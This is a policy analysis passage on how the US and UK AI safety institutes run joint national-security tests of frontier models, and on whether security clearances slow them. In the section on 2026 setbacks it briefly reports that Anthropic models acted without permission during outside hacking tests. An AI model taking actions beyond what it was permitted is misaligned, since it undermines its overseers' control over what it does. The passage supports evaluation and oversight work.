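| Shared questions, secret grading | All 10, with 4 as secret graders | Permission to share the secret marks | Answers and open marks, but not the other side's secret marks |
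| Small cleared group | 4 | Visits, labels, rooms and any missing clearance | Everything the group may read; the other 6 rely on its word |
| Separate national tests | 6 and 4, working apart | Doing the work twice | Very little beyond the conclusion |

Shared questions with separate secret grading look like the best choice for most chemical and biological tests. All ten people can contribute, each government keeps control of its intelligence, and the institutes still have an open result if the secret grading runs late. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that CAISI's agreements also cover testing after release, so American graders at least would have a basis for continuing.

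A cleared group would be worth the trouble if the most useful questions were secret. Open questions might then miss the danger completely, and only a cleared group could put the same secret questions to the model and discuss the answers. It would also be worth the trouble if the two sides' secret scores differed widely and a decision about the model's release depended on which side was right.

None of the four can serve as a joint test if one institute cannot get the model. CAISI could run AISI's open questions and send back the answers, which would fit the 2024 promise to share access. But the developer would have to agree, and the White House would probably object if it had already asked the developer to keep the model from AISI.

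### Do clearances hold joint testing back?

The public evidence does not show that clearances are the main obstacle. The institutes completed and published three joint tests, including two that covered biology. AISI also publishes biological research, including two studies in October 2026. One examined whether removing dangerous data from a protein model's training makes the model safer, and the other examined whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from a published description.

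The documented setbacks of 2026 had causes that faster vetting would not have fixed. Anthropic withheld one model from AISI, and the White House asked two companies to hold back other models. Anthropic also paused some outside hacking tests after its models had acted without permission. Moonshot's hosting limited the Kimi K3 test, and CAISI has little money or staff for joint work.

Even a high clearance does not guarantee access to a model. Staff at the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, presumably hold some of the highest clearances in the American government. But parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

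The published tests are a biased sample, though. The institutes are most likely to publish tests that needed no secret information, and a secret test that stalled over a clearance would probably leave no public record. The published tests show that the institutes can do useful work together without secret information, but they are very weak evidence about how a secret test would go.

There is some indirect evidence on the other side. Both institutes ask for high clearances for some chemical and biological posts, and CAISI's agreements provide for classified testing, so both evidently expect to need secret information for some of this work. Both joint tests in 2024 covered biology, while the one in 2026 covered only hacking. The institutes may have started doing their joint biology work in secret, or a week may have been too short to include it.

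Clearances could also weaken joint tests without delaying them. A manager who expects a visit to take six weeks to arrange, but has the model for only three, will sensibly plan an open test instead. That test finishes on time, so nobody records a delay, but the graders never compare the answers with secret intelligence. This seems more likely than a joint test stopping while someone waits for DV.

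The institutes could measure the effect quite easily. For each test, they could record when the computers were ready, when the developer gave access, and when the last clearance or visit approval arrived. If the computers were ready on day 9, access came on day 12 and the last approval arrived on day 20, clearances delayed the test by eight days. If access came only on day 25, faster approval would have made no difference. They should also note any secret part of a test they dropped during planning, and why.

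Clearances may become more important if the White House and the security agencies take more control of American testing. If they classify more of the results, AISI will need more people with DV just to read what its partner has found.
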